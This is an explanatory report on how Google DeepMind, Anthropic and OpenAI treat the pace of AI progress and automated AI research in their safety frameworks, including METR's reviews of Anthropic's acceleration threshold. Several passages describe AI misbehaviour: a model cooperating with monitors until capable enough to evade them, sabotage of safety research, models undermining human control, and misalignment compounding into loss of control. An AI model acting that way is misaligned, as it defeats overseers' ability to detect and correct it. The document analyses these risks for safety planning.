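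Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to a hundred skills, and a new model's success rate on one of them jumps from 5 to 95 per cent. The average score rises by less than one percentage point. If that skill is finding weaknesses in the software that runs power stations, the average score is a poor guide to the danger.

Real benchmarks show a similar but milder pattern. Shah and colleagues cite research that predicted average scores on two broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Scores on individual tasks were often unpredictable even when the average was predictable.

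General capability is therefore continuous in inputs, but the skill is not. General capability can also be continuous in calendar time, because research need not have sped up. The skill is discontinuous relative to oversight if it appears between two rounds of testing, and if no test covers it, the developer may not discover it even in the next round.

Shah and colleagues argue that a narrow leap is less dangerous than a broad one, because a real task needs many skills and the model's other weaknesses will hold it back. This argument becomes less reassuring as models improve, because a narrow leap could supply the one skill a model still lacks for an attack.

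### What learning from each model requires

A developer who learns from each model needs continuity in inputs, because otherwise the lessons may not apply to the next model. *takes on takeoff* lists several ways a jump could invalidate those lessons. For example, alignment techniques that worked before the jump may stop working, and methods in which AI systems supervise slightly smarter ones depend on the difference staying small.

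Other things besides general capability also have to change smoothly. *Continuity Assumptions* observes that someone could consistently expect both a continuous takeoff and a sudden change in how general AI systems are, although people's views on the two tend to go together. To use the trend to predict the next model, the developer needs smooth progress in the abilities that could do serious harm, and needs to know how much AI is contributing to research.

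Continuity relative to oversight gives the developer a chance to apply lessons from earlier systems. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* argues that people can deal with problems as they come up if each AI system is only slightly better than earlier ones, including those that monitor it. The developer partly controls this kind of continuity, whereas continuity in inputs depends mostly on how the technology works. The change between two reviews is roughly the pace of progress multiplied by the time between them, so a developer can keep it small by reviewing more often or by slowing its research. More frequent reviews help only if they are as thorough as before.

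In principle, the method doesn't need progress to be continuous in calendar time. If research became ten times faster and so did testing, review and correction, the developer would learn as much from each model as it does now. But people do some of this work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect AI to help with oversight, for example through better monitoring tools, but warn that human and institutional responses may not speed up with AI. A company that makes no assumption about calendar time therefore has to work out which parts of its oversight AI can accelerate and how long the rest will take.

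## How Google DeepMind pairs continuity with acceleration

Google DeepMind's safety plan makes no assumption about the pace of progress in calendar time. Shah and colleagues think AI might speed up its own development so much that nobody should rely on a steady yearly pace, but they still rely on gradual progress of another kind. They make five assumptions about how AGI will arrive:

- The current paradigm continues. Developers keep improving AI mainly through learning and search, with more compute, more data and better algorithms.
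- There is no human ceiling. AI does not stop improving at a task once it matches the best people.
- Timelines are uncertain. Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, but it could also take much longer.
- Progress may accelerate, because automated research could feed on itself.
- Progress is approximately continuous. General capabilities make no large jumps relative to the inputs that produce them.

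The last two appear to conflict, since one allows for an explosion of progress and the other rules out large jumps.

### The evidence for acceleration

Shah and colleagues claim only that a runaway loop is plausible enough to plan for. The researchers they cite disagree widely. William Nordhaus put economic growth of 20 per cent a year at least a century away, while Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill thought it more likely than not that AI would lead to a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. Much of the disagreement is about how far machines can substitute for people, including in coming up with new ideas.

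Those estimates concern the whole economy or technology in general. For AI research in particular, Shah and colleagues use a standard growth model, in which A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the research input:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of efficiency, and θ is a constant. A larger λ means that extra research effort helps more, and a larger β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, c. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so I = cA. Substituting this gives:

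dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

The outcome depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each takes longer and the loop fades.

Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software. The estimate for computer chess, which has the best data, was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be 1. For computer vision and three other areas, the median estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model overstates growth by leaving out the experiments that research needs, and understates it by holding compute fixed. Shah and colleagues conclude that such a loop is possible but that the evidence is not conclusive.

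They also cite surveys of AI researchers. In the latest, the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth two years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That chance is too high to leave out of a safety plan, even if most of these researchers think explosive growth is unlikely.

### What approximate continuity covers

Shah and colleagues assume continuity relative to inputs, meaning that general capabilities will rise "fairly smoothly and predictably" with compute, research effort and data. They explicitly make no similar assumption about calendar time. Acceleration would violate their assumption only if capabilities accelerated relative to those inputs. A hundredfold increase in the amount of research would not count as a jump, but a discovery that made each unit of research a hundred times more productive would.

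Because the assumption is only of "approximate" continuity, it allows sudden improvements if the model does not go from incapable to reliable in a single step, if the improvements are rare enough to handle with reasonable resources, and if they affect a narrow ability rather than everything at once. Shah and colleagues do not quantify how many sudden improvements, or how broad a one, would violate the assumption.

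Part of their evidence comes from the history of technology. Katja Grace and colleagues searched for cases in which a technology leapt ahead of its trend. They found several leaps equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but judged that the chance of one in AI was fairly low. One reason to expect such leaps to be rare when many people work on a problem is that the work divides into many subproblems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If solving any one of them is enough for progress, total progress is the sum of many partly independent efforts, and the surprises tend to average out.

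That averaging might work less well for automated research because thousands of copies of one model, unlike thousands of human researchers, may have much the same ideas and make much the same mistakes. A better model could also improve every line of research as soon as it became available.

The rest of the evidence comes mainly from studies of how performance changes with scale. Shah and colleagues also cite Samir Gadre and colleagues, who used experiments with a twentieth of the compute to predict a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues analysed eight benchmarks across many families of models and found one main component, something like general competence, that rose smoothly as compute grew 100,000-fold.

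These studies are good evidence that progress is smooth relative to compute. But automated research would mostly increase research effort, and there is much less evidence that progress is smooth relative to that. The estimates of r relate software efficiency to research effort, but they are rough and come mostly from other kinds of software.

The counterargument that Shah and colleagues find most compelling is that AI might cross a threshold, such as a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities at once. Something like this has happened on a small scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step helps only once the model is large enough. Even so, average performance with this technique improves smoothly with scale, and other technologies also have thresholds but rarely see jumps. Shah and colleagues therefore expect thresholds to matter little.

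Google DeepMind is more worried that someone outside the company could find a way, with few resources, to get much more out of a model already in use. Users could then gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety, even though the developer had barely increased its compute or research.

If the assumption were badly wrong, learning from each model would no longer work. In the extreme case Shah and colleagues give, AI goes in a single step from current chatbots to systems that make all human economic activity obsolete, and developers would very likely have missed some major problem. Smaller failures of the assumption would cost money, because developers need wider safety margins when progress is less predictable, and a crash effort after each surprise is too expensive to be routine. If progress were unpredictable enough, no developer could afford adequate protection.

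### How the two assumptions fit together

Shah and colleagues discuss the apparent conflict directly. They think that once AI reaches expert level at AI research, there is "a significant chance" of a large jump in capability relative to time. Their reasons for relying on continuity anyway can be set out in steps:

1. General capabilities rise smoothly with compute, data and research effort.
2. Research by AI systems counts as research effort, just as research by people does.
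3. Automation speeds up progress by adding research effort, not by making capability leap for a given amount of effort.
4. Capability can therefore surge in calendar time and still follow its usual curve against the inputs.
5. AI can speed up safety research about as much as it speeds up research on capabilities.
6. Each step in capability will therefore still come with enough safety work to learn from it.

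The second step is close to a definition. The third is plausible as long as AI systems do the same sort of research as people, which Shah and colleagues expect for the foreseeable future. For instance, they do not expect a system to edit its own weights, and they leave the risks of that to later work. But the third step would be hard to check, because there is no agreed way to measure AI research effort. Ten thousand agents running trivial experiments may contribute less than one good researcher, and if people judge effort by the progress it produces, capability will look continuous whatever happens.

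The fifth step matters most because the first four establish only that progress is smooth, which doesn't help a developer that has no time to study it. Shah and colleagues argue for leaving some risks until later, but only "as long as we accelerate safety and security research in parallel".

Suppose that one step in capability takes twelve months, during which a safety team completes a hundred studies. AI then makes capabilities research ten times faster and safety research five times faster. The next step takes a little over five weeks, and the team completes fifty studies in that time, half as many as during the previous step, despite working faster.

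Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capabilities research by similar amounts at first, because it is about to speed up tasks that both share, such as running experiments and building datasets. They find it hard to predict which will benefit more later. If capabilities research gained a large lead, developers might have to invest more in automating safety work, but Shah and colleagues leave the details until they know what future systems can do.

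That work also has to be trustworthy. Shah and colleagues expect each generation of AI to help align the next, a process they call bootstrapping, and AI ultimately to do the vast majority of the thinking that safety requires. Their first line of defence is to train a model to pursue the right goals. The second, in case that fails, is to limit what a badly behaved model can do through monitoring and restricted access. Only the first supports bootstrapping, because monitoring might stop a model from causing a disaster without making it do its best to align a successor, and subtle sabotage of new research would be hard to spot. So developers need to align the first automated safety researchers reasonably well before they can count on the speedup, and they will have to do much of that alignment work at a human pace.

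The extended abstract rules out large jumps in capability only "given relatively gradual increases in the inputs". If a company hands the last human step in its research to AI and its research effort rises tenfold in a week, the increase in inputs is not gradual. The assumption then doesn't cover what happens to capability that week, so it remains true but offers no protection. Such a surge would also shorten the warning developers get. Shah and colleagues prepare for abilities that could arise over the next several increases in scale, which may take years at today's pace but only weeks during a surge.

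### Mowshowitz's objection

In *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted most of the plan's assumptions but called approximate continuity "scary as all hell" and was not confident that it would hold. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already looked like jumps to outsiders, and he expected larger ones once AI began to speed up its own development. He also wanted to know how large, frequent or general a jump would have to be to break the assumption, and how heavily Google relied on it.

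A commenter beneath the article, apparently one of the plan's authors, wrote that those three models were "firmly within our definition of continuity" and that the plan should handle larger jumps than those models made. The commenter suggested that a new release may look like a leap to a user when the developer has watched the model improve gradually, and added that continuous progress can still be very fast and that the plan's authors could be wrong about jumps.

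The reply answers part of the question. Google DeepMind's researchers think they can cope with a bigger step than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but admit they could not cope with a step from chatbots to the end of human work. Almost all the steps of practical interest fall between those two. The distinction between users and developers is fair, but it does little to reassure governments and outside testers, who are in the users' position.

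Mowshowitz also objected that a system's behaviour can change abruptly when a new strategy starts to work, even if capabilities rise perfectly smoothly. For example, a model might cooperate with its monitors until it became just capable enough to evade them. Its capability would have risen only slightly, but tests of the previous model would have given false reassurance. This seems the more serious objection, because the evidence for continuity is about models' capabilities rather than how they use them.

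He wanted Google to also have a rougher plan for sudden jumps, though he did not think it should plan mainly for them. The plan would settle in advance who could raise the alarm and what would happen next, because the pressure to carry on would be intense. The reply did not address this suggestion. One reader said the assumption was convenient for a company that wanted to keep racing ahead. Another found it reasonable but not certain enough to use in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The second judgement fits the evidence well. Jumps have been rare, but automated research would greatly change the conditions under which that record was set.

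### Speed and autonomy in the Frontier Safety Framework

If Google DeepMind cannot count on a steady pace, it has good reason to watch for a change in it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, contains two capability thresholds for machine learning research and development, or ML R&D:

- A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress is, as a result, "substantially accelerating from historical rates".
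- It reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" if it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to make AI more capable, at about the same total cost.

The acceleration threshold measures speed in calendar time, about which the safety plan makes no assumption. A model could cross it while people still made every important decision. The automation threshold measures autonomy at a given cost, so a model could cross it if it replaced a team at the same pace and price. Google's models could therefore cross the two thresholds in either order.

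The acceleration threshold has a practical weakness, because a model crosses it only after speeding up progress. The automation threshold is about what a model can do, so Google can test for it before relying on the model. Google also sets alert thresholds, which should give warning that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google does not say how much acceleration is "substantial" or which years set the historical rate.

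For most dangers, a developer has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers to elicit a harmful ability. Google doubts that anyone will put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own record of progress as evidence alongside its tests. This approach is sensible because the company will probably notice faster research in its own work before a benchmark reveals it, but outsiders have to rely on the company's reading of private information. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the latest changes but criticised the continued reliance on internal judgement.

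Google says it may test more often if the rate of progress suggests that its safety margin is no longer adequate. This part of the framework comes closest to protecting continuity relative to oversight, but it doesn't commit Google to more frequent testing. The company reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to doubt that it is adequate. In the ten-step example, the last four steps together took a year.

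The scope of the research thresholds has changed since the first version. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, shows that the May 2024 framework treated autonomy and machine learning research as separate areas of risk. In version 3.0, released in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its protocols for advanced research abilities to large-scale use inside the company, saying that this could also be dangerous. The change matters because a model can speed up research without being released to the public.

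Version 3.1 (April 2026) put the research thresholds in one area with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this was still the newest version in late September. It lists six changes from the version's change log, none of which altered the wording of the two research thresholds. The combined area gained a lower, "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it understands its circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

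Combining the two risks makes sense if AI will do safety research, because a model that can evade oversight could also sabotage that research. But none of these levels measures whether safety research is speeding up as much as capabilities research, so Google could stay below all three even if the fifth step of the argument were already failing.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), which assesses a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but reported that some components of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. This is compatible with Kavukcuoglu's remarks on self-improvement a month later, if AI has sped up parts of the process without yet speeding up the whole by much. But without a figure for "substantially", nobody outside Google can tell how close that is to the acceleration threshold.

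## How Anthropic turns faster progress into a policy threshold

Google has not said how much acceleration would count as "substantial", but since March 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has treated a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a capability threshold. Anthropic has reworded the definition several times, and the changes affect which kinds of acceleration count.

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024. Its concern, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that AI capable of significantly advancing AI development could bring rapid and unpredictable progress, "potentially outpacing our ability to evaluate and address emerging risks". Progress would then no longer be gradual relative to oversight. Anthropic also thought this ability might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

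### The two thresholds of March 2025

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) split the threshold in two. A model would reach "AI R&D-4" if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It would reach "AI R&D-5" if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic defined this as a one-year gain in effective compute equal to two years of progress at the average rate between early 2018 and early 2024.

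AI R&D-4 measures autonomy and AI R&D-5 measures speed, much like Google's pair of research thresholds. To put a figure on speed, Anthropic multiplied three estimates of yearly progress. Training compute for frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and improvements made after training another threefold:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two years at that rate multiply effective compute by 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

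Anthropic took the first two estimates from published research, but the third was informal, and squaring the total magnifies any error in it. If improvements after training were worth twofold a year, the threshold would fall to about 550-fold, and if they were worth fourfold, it would rise to about 2,200-fold. Still, outsiders could check and dispute this arithmetic, which is harder to do with the later versions.

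The 2025 definition of acceleration also concerned the world's most capable model, whoever had built it, and did not depend on why effective compute had grown. A huge increase in spending on chips could have satisfied it even if people were still doing all the research.

The entry-level threshold was the first to become difficult to assess. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. The word "fully" in the threshold is part of the difficulty, because a model may do most of a junior researcher's work but fail at a few tasks, and staff can reasonably disagree about how much those tasks matter. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, rather than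 rely on its determination alone.

### Faster progress or more productive researchers

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which kept the factor of two but now described it as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the pace at which models improve or doubling what each researcher gets done. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace at which models' aggregate capabilities improve.

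Researcher uplift is how many times as much a researcher produces with AI as without it. The acceleration factor is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate before AI contributed much to the research. Because research is only one of the things that make models better, the acceleration factor may be much lower than the uplift.

Anthropic gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If compute still grows only threefold that year, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which would otherwise take three years.

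Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends the calculation to the labour a speedup requires. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, but was writing in a personal capacity. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that economists often use, if the two matter equally and the supply of computing power stays on its earlier trend, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the speedup. Tripling the pace of finding better algorithms therefore takes nine times the labour.

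Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that, after several months of doubled progress, researchers would need about a tenfold uplift, though the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

In the same model, if AI doubled researchers' output, algorithmic progress would speed up by about 40 per cent and, in Anthropic's example, overall progress by only about 20 per cent. Under the other reading of version 3.0, the company might then have crossed its threshold with little change in how fast its models improved. It might even have done so by the time of the clarification. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Anthropic's best model as without AI, although Anthropic thought the true uplift was somewhat lower.

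Anthropic had good grounds for calling the April change a clarification, though a sceptic could see it as a convenient way to raise the threshold. The 2025 version had also measured overall progress, through effective compute. Overall progress is also the better measure of how quickly the next model will differ from the last.

### The test of what caused the speed-up

Under version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it determines that either of these is true:

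- Replacement: its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
- Acceleration: AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

The replacement test is much harder to meet than AI R&D-4, which required a model to replace one junior researcher. The July policy has no threshold at that lower level. Anthropic says only that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter safeguards. Until it adds one, a model could take over all the entry-level work without meeting either test.

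The acceleration test is met only if Anthropic observes or expects aggregate capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The rate must also be twice the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such contributions. These baselines replace the 2018–2024 average. They keep Anthropic from mistaking a return to the pace of an earlier, human-driven boom for the start of automation. They also make the test harder to meet if progress after 2024 was faster than the old average before AI contributed much.

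It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend would therefore probably lead to even greater acceleration. This standard is cautious because Anthropic need not prove that AI was responsible. However, Anthropic does have to conclude that progress has doubled or is about to.

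Asking what caused the faster progress makes sense if the aim is to detect a feedback loop, because AI that improves AI may bring the next improvement sooner, whereas buying twice as many chips does not in itself speed up the next purchase. But the cause hardly matters to a safety team trying to learn from each model. If a surge in spending halves the time between equally large steps in capability, the team has half as long to study each one, even though Anthropic's threshold has not been crossed.

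Under the July revision, AI's contribution also does not meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in other inputs. Suppose slower compute growth would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools double it again. Models then improve as fast as before, so the threshold is not met, even though progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic reasoned that if a slowdown in other inputs keeps cancelling out AI's contribution, there may be a strong case for expecting the steady pace to continue. It intends the threshold to identify "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which it says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

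That reasoning holds as long as the slowdown lasts. If a delayed shipment of chips were the cause, the pace could double within months once the chips arrived. A steady pace can also hide a growing dependence on AI. People may understand less and less of the research that goes into each model, which widens the oversight gap that Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe.

### What a factor of two measures

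Anthropic had to pick some threshold, and a doubling of the pace of progress is sensible in that it comes well before progress is ten or a hundred times faster. A company can still adapt to having half as much time for each step in capability, at least if it starts early.

The factor measures calendar time, though, so it does not show whether oversight is keeping up. If testing and correction became slower, Anthropic could fall behind even at 1.5 times the old pace. An aggregate measure can also miss a jump in one dangerous skill, just as an average benchmark score can.

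A doubling also doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating. AI might speed up research once, by taking over most of the programming, and then leave it at a new steady pace. Or each improvement might bring the next one sooner. The pace of progress would double in both cases, so Anthropic tries to distinguish them by asking whether the trend would lead to greater acceleration. The threshold is therefore partly a forecast, and informed people with the same data can disagree about it.

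### Three possible futures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the wider context for this threshold and describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls. More compute and data might not give models the judgement that distinguishes a great researcher from a competent one, or the world might run short of chips or electricity. Anthropic includes this future "for completeness" but considers it unlikely, because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve, with no sign of a bend. It expects major changes even if models stop improving, since organisations have barely begun to use existing ones.

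In the second future, which Anthropic thinks likely, efficiency gains compound. AI does much of the development work under human direction, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

The third scenario is full recursive self-improvement. The pace of progress then depends entirely on how much compute the AI systems have and how quickly they find more efficient algorithms. AI runs a "virtual lab", and people mostly oversee and check it. Anthropic finds this scenario plausible but does not say how likely it is.

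Anthropic does not sort these futures by the kinds of continuity that the safety plans need, but its descriptions allow a rough classification:

| Future | Anthropic's view | Continuity in inputs | Continuity in calendar time | Continuity relative to oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trend stalls | Unlikely | Yes, though further inputs add less | No, but only because progress slows | Yes |
| Efficiency gains compound | Likely | Probably | No, if the gains make models improve much faster | Only while human reviewers keep up |
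| Full recursive self-improvement | Plausible, not inevitable | Possible | No, unless compute or harder problems hold it back | Only if oversight also speeds up enormously |

A stall in AI progress would be the easiest case for safety work, but it might not last. Anthropic says further progress might then need a new idea on the scale of the Transformer. If someone found one after years of slow progress, the next models could differ sharply from those safety researchers had been studying.

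The second future is the hardest to classify because people would still be in charge. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace. The company has already found that people cannot review code as quickly as AI writes it, and that staff have many more ideas and projects than they can pursue. If new work has to wait for a human reviewer, research slows down and the reviewer still sees all of it. This bottleneck therefore protects continuity relative to oversight, but the company has a strong commercial reason to remove it.

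Full recursive self-improvement removes much of that protection. Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in present models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. The company might also fail to build the tools to detect this. More hopefully, the models might be aligned and capable enough to find safety methods that people have missed, or wise enough to stop development if they cannot.

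In each of these futures, inputs could change abruptly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges, as one limitation of its misalignment assessment, that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

In the future Anthropic considers likely, the company would probably meet the acceleration test, perhaps long before AI could replace its research staff. By the autumn of 2026, people were arguing about whether Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

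### METR's first review

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether it has crossed its thresholds. The February 2026 report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low for Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted that conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

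Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

More broadly, METR criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate AI research before it could fully automate it. This is a serious omission because Anthropic has a threshold for acceleration, and evidence that a model cannot replace a researcher does not rule out that it speeds up research.

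METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. So Anthropic seems to have been right about Opus 4.6, but its method would not have been reliable for a model closer to the threshold.

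### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The next models were closer to the threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic, in its August Risk Report, saw signs that its models' ability to automate research was accelerating, though it was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

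The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's clearest evaluations had saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that further improvement did not register. Anthropic therefore had to estimate the acceleration from less direct evidence.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read a private version of the report in which Anthropic sounded less certain. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using that version's figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

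METR's suggestion is fair. Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, and the company had a reason to think the true figure was lower. But nobody can measure AI progress accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. A reader deciding how urgently to prepare would have found it more useful to know that Anthropic was about as close to the threshold as it could measure.

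### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it "plausible" that these models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning threshold should be crossed while the danger is still low.

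The review was part of a larger investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a legitimate concern if the evidence describes better ways to build AI. The redactions also prevent outsiders from checking whether the company has met its own definition. Seeing the evidence might not settle the question, because much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

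METR's assessment found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was probably the main reason they were still improving at this pace. Cotra compared those findings with the July policy and went further than METR's review, concluding that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra did not work on the investigation or see the unredacted version.

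This natural reading depends on some doubtful steps. The true speed-up could be well below twofold, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3. Brinsa also reports that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Anthropic's threshold concerns aggregate capabilities, and models might be improving more slowly at work without a clear goal or a way to check the answer.

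The baseline also matters, but the uncertainty about it favours Cotra. According to Mowshowitz, METR's comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, so AI may already have been speeding up research later in that period. The acceleration might be greater than METR's estimate if it were measured against the pace of research without AI.

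The remaining requirement is that the trend should probably lead to greater acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent this. Cotra considers further acceleration a reasonable default expectation. Someone who expected AI's contribution to level off could accept the factor of two and still deny that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

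Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was unlikely to have reached a threshold, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed" it. Under the current policy, the company has to determine that it has met the threshold before it counts as crossed. An estimate just below two, with an admission that the true figure might be above two, would probably have counted as a crossing under the 2025 policy but does not have to count as one now.

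The policy classifies a model that crosses the threshold as "highly capable" and requires Anthropic to obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that it redacts significantly. Anthropic's conclusion in August did not trigger that requirement, but the company gave METR the private report anyway. Other commitments, including some about delaying development, also depend on whether a model is classified as highly capable.

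Anthropic has since moved closer to its critics. In its IPO filing, which Cotra quotes, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, so the statement is not a probability forecast. But it is consistent with the private estimate from the summer, and it leaves Anthropic and Cotra only a short time apart on when the threshold will be met.

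## How OpenAI treats the automated researcher and full self-improvement

OpenAI plans to learn from each system how to make the next one safe, which depends on its view that progress towards AGI is continuous. On its safety page, OpenAI argues that if progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", partly because it gives society time to adapt. OpenAI also says it may be wrong about how progress will unfold.

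OpenAI treats the automated researcher, which it aims to build by March 2028, as a further step on this path. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that the system would work under human supervision and enable "iterative improvements" in deep learning and alignment. Fortune (2026) reported that the system would set its own research questions and need less human input than the research intern. OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* describes a team that builds systems to "accelerate and ultimately conduct" the company's research. According to Pachocki, OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics by focusing on it, but considers self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent.

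The argument for learning through deployment only partly applies to an automated researcher. OpenAI made that argument mainly about models it releases to the public, whereas an automated researcher can work inside the company. Staff could then learn from its mistakes, but outside users could not report them, and society could not adapt to a system it does not see. A member of the OpenAI team that published the September data wrote of recursive self-improvement that "by default it will only be seen inside a few frontier AI labs".

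### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement used to be part of a broader category, model autonomy. OpenAI separated it because of the risk of "a hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". It has two levels:

- **High:** the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each of them had "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they could do in 2024.
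- **Critical:** the model is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, two of its earlier reasoning models, sped up to take four weeks. This implies that such a step took about twenty weeks in 2024.

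At High, the only safeguard the framework specifically requires for self-improvement is stronger security. OpenAI also wants to have made significant progress by then on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It says new capabilities and risks could emerge too quickly for its current oversight practices to identify and reduce them. In that case, progress would not be gradual relative to oversight, even if each model were only slightly better than the last.

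The halt need not be long. The framework prescribes the same response to Critical cybersecurity capability, and OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach that level. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, judged them sufficient and released the model in September 2026. Sufficient safeguards would be harder to identify for self-improvement. Many of the cybersecurity safeguards keep users from misusing a model, but the danger in self-improvement is that OpenAI's own research goes too fast for its staff to oversee.

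### The level that current models have reached

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying it when it assessed GPT-6 Astra. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union, but said that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

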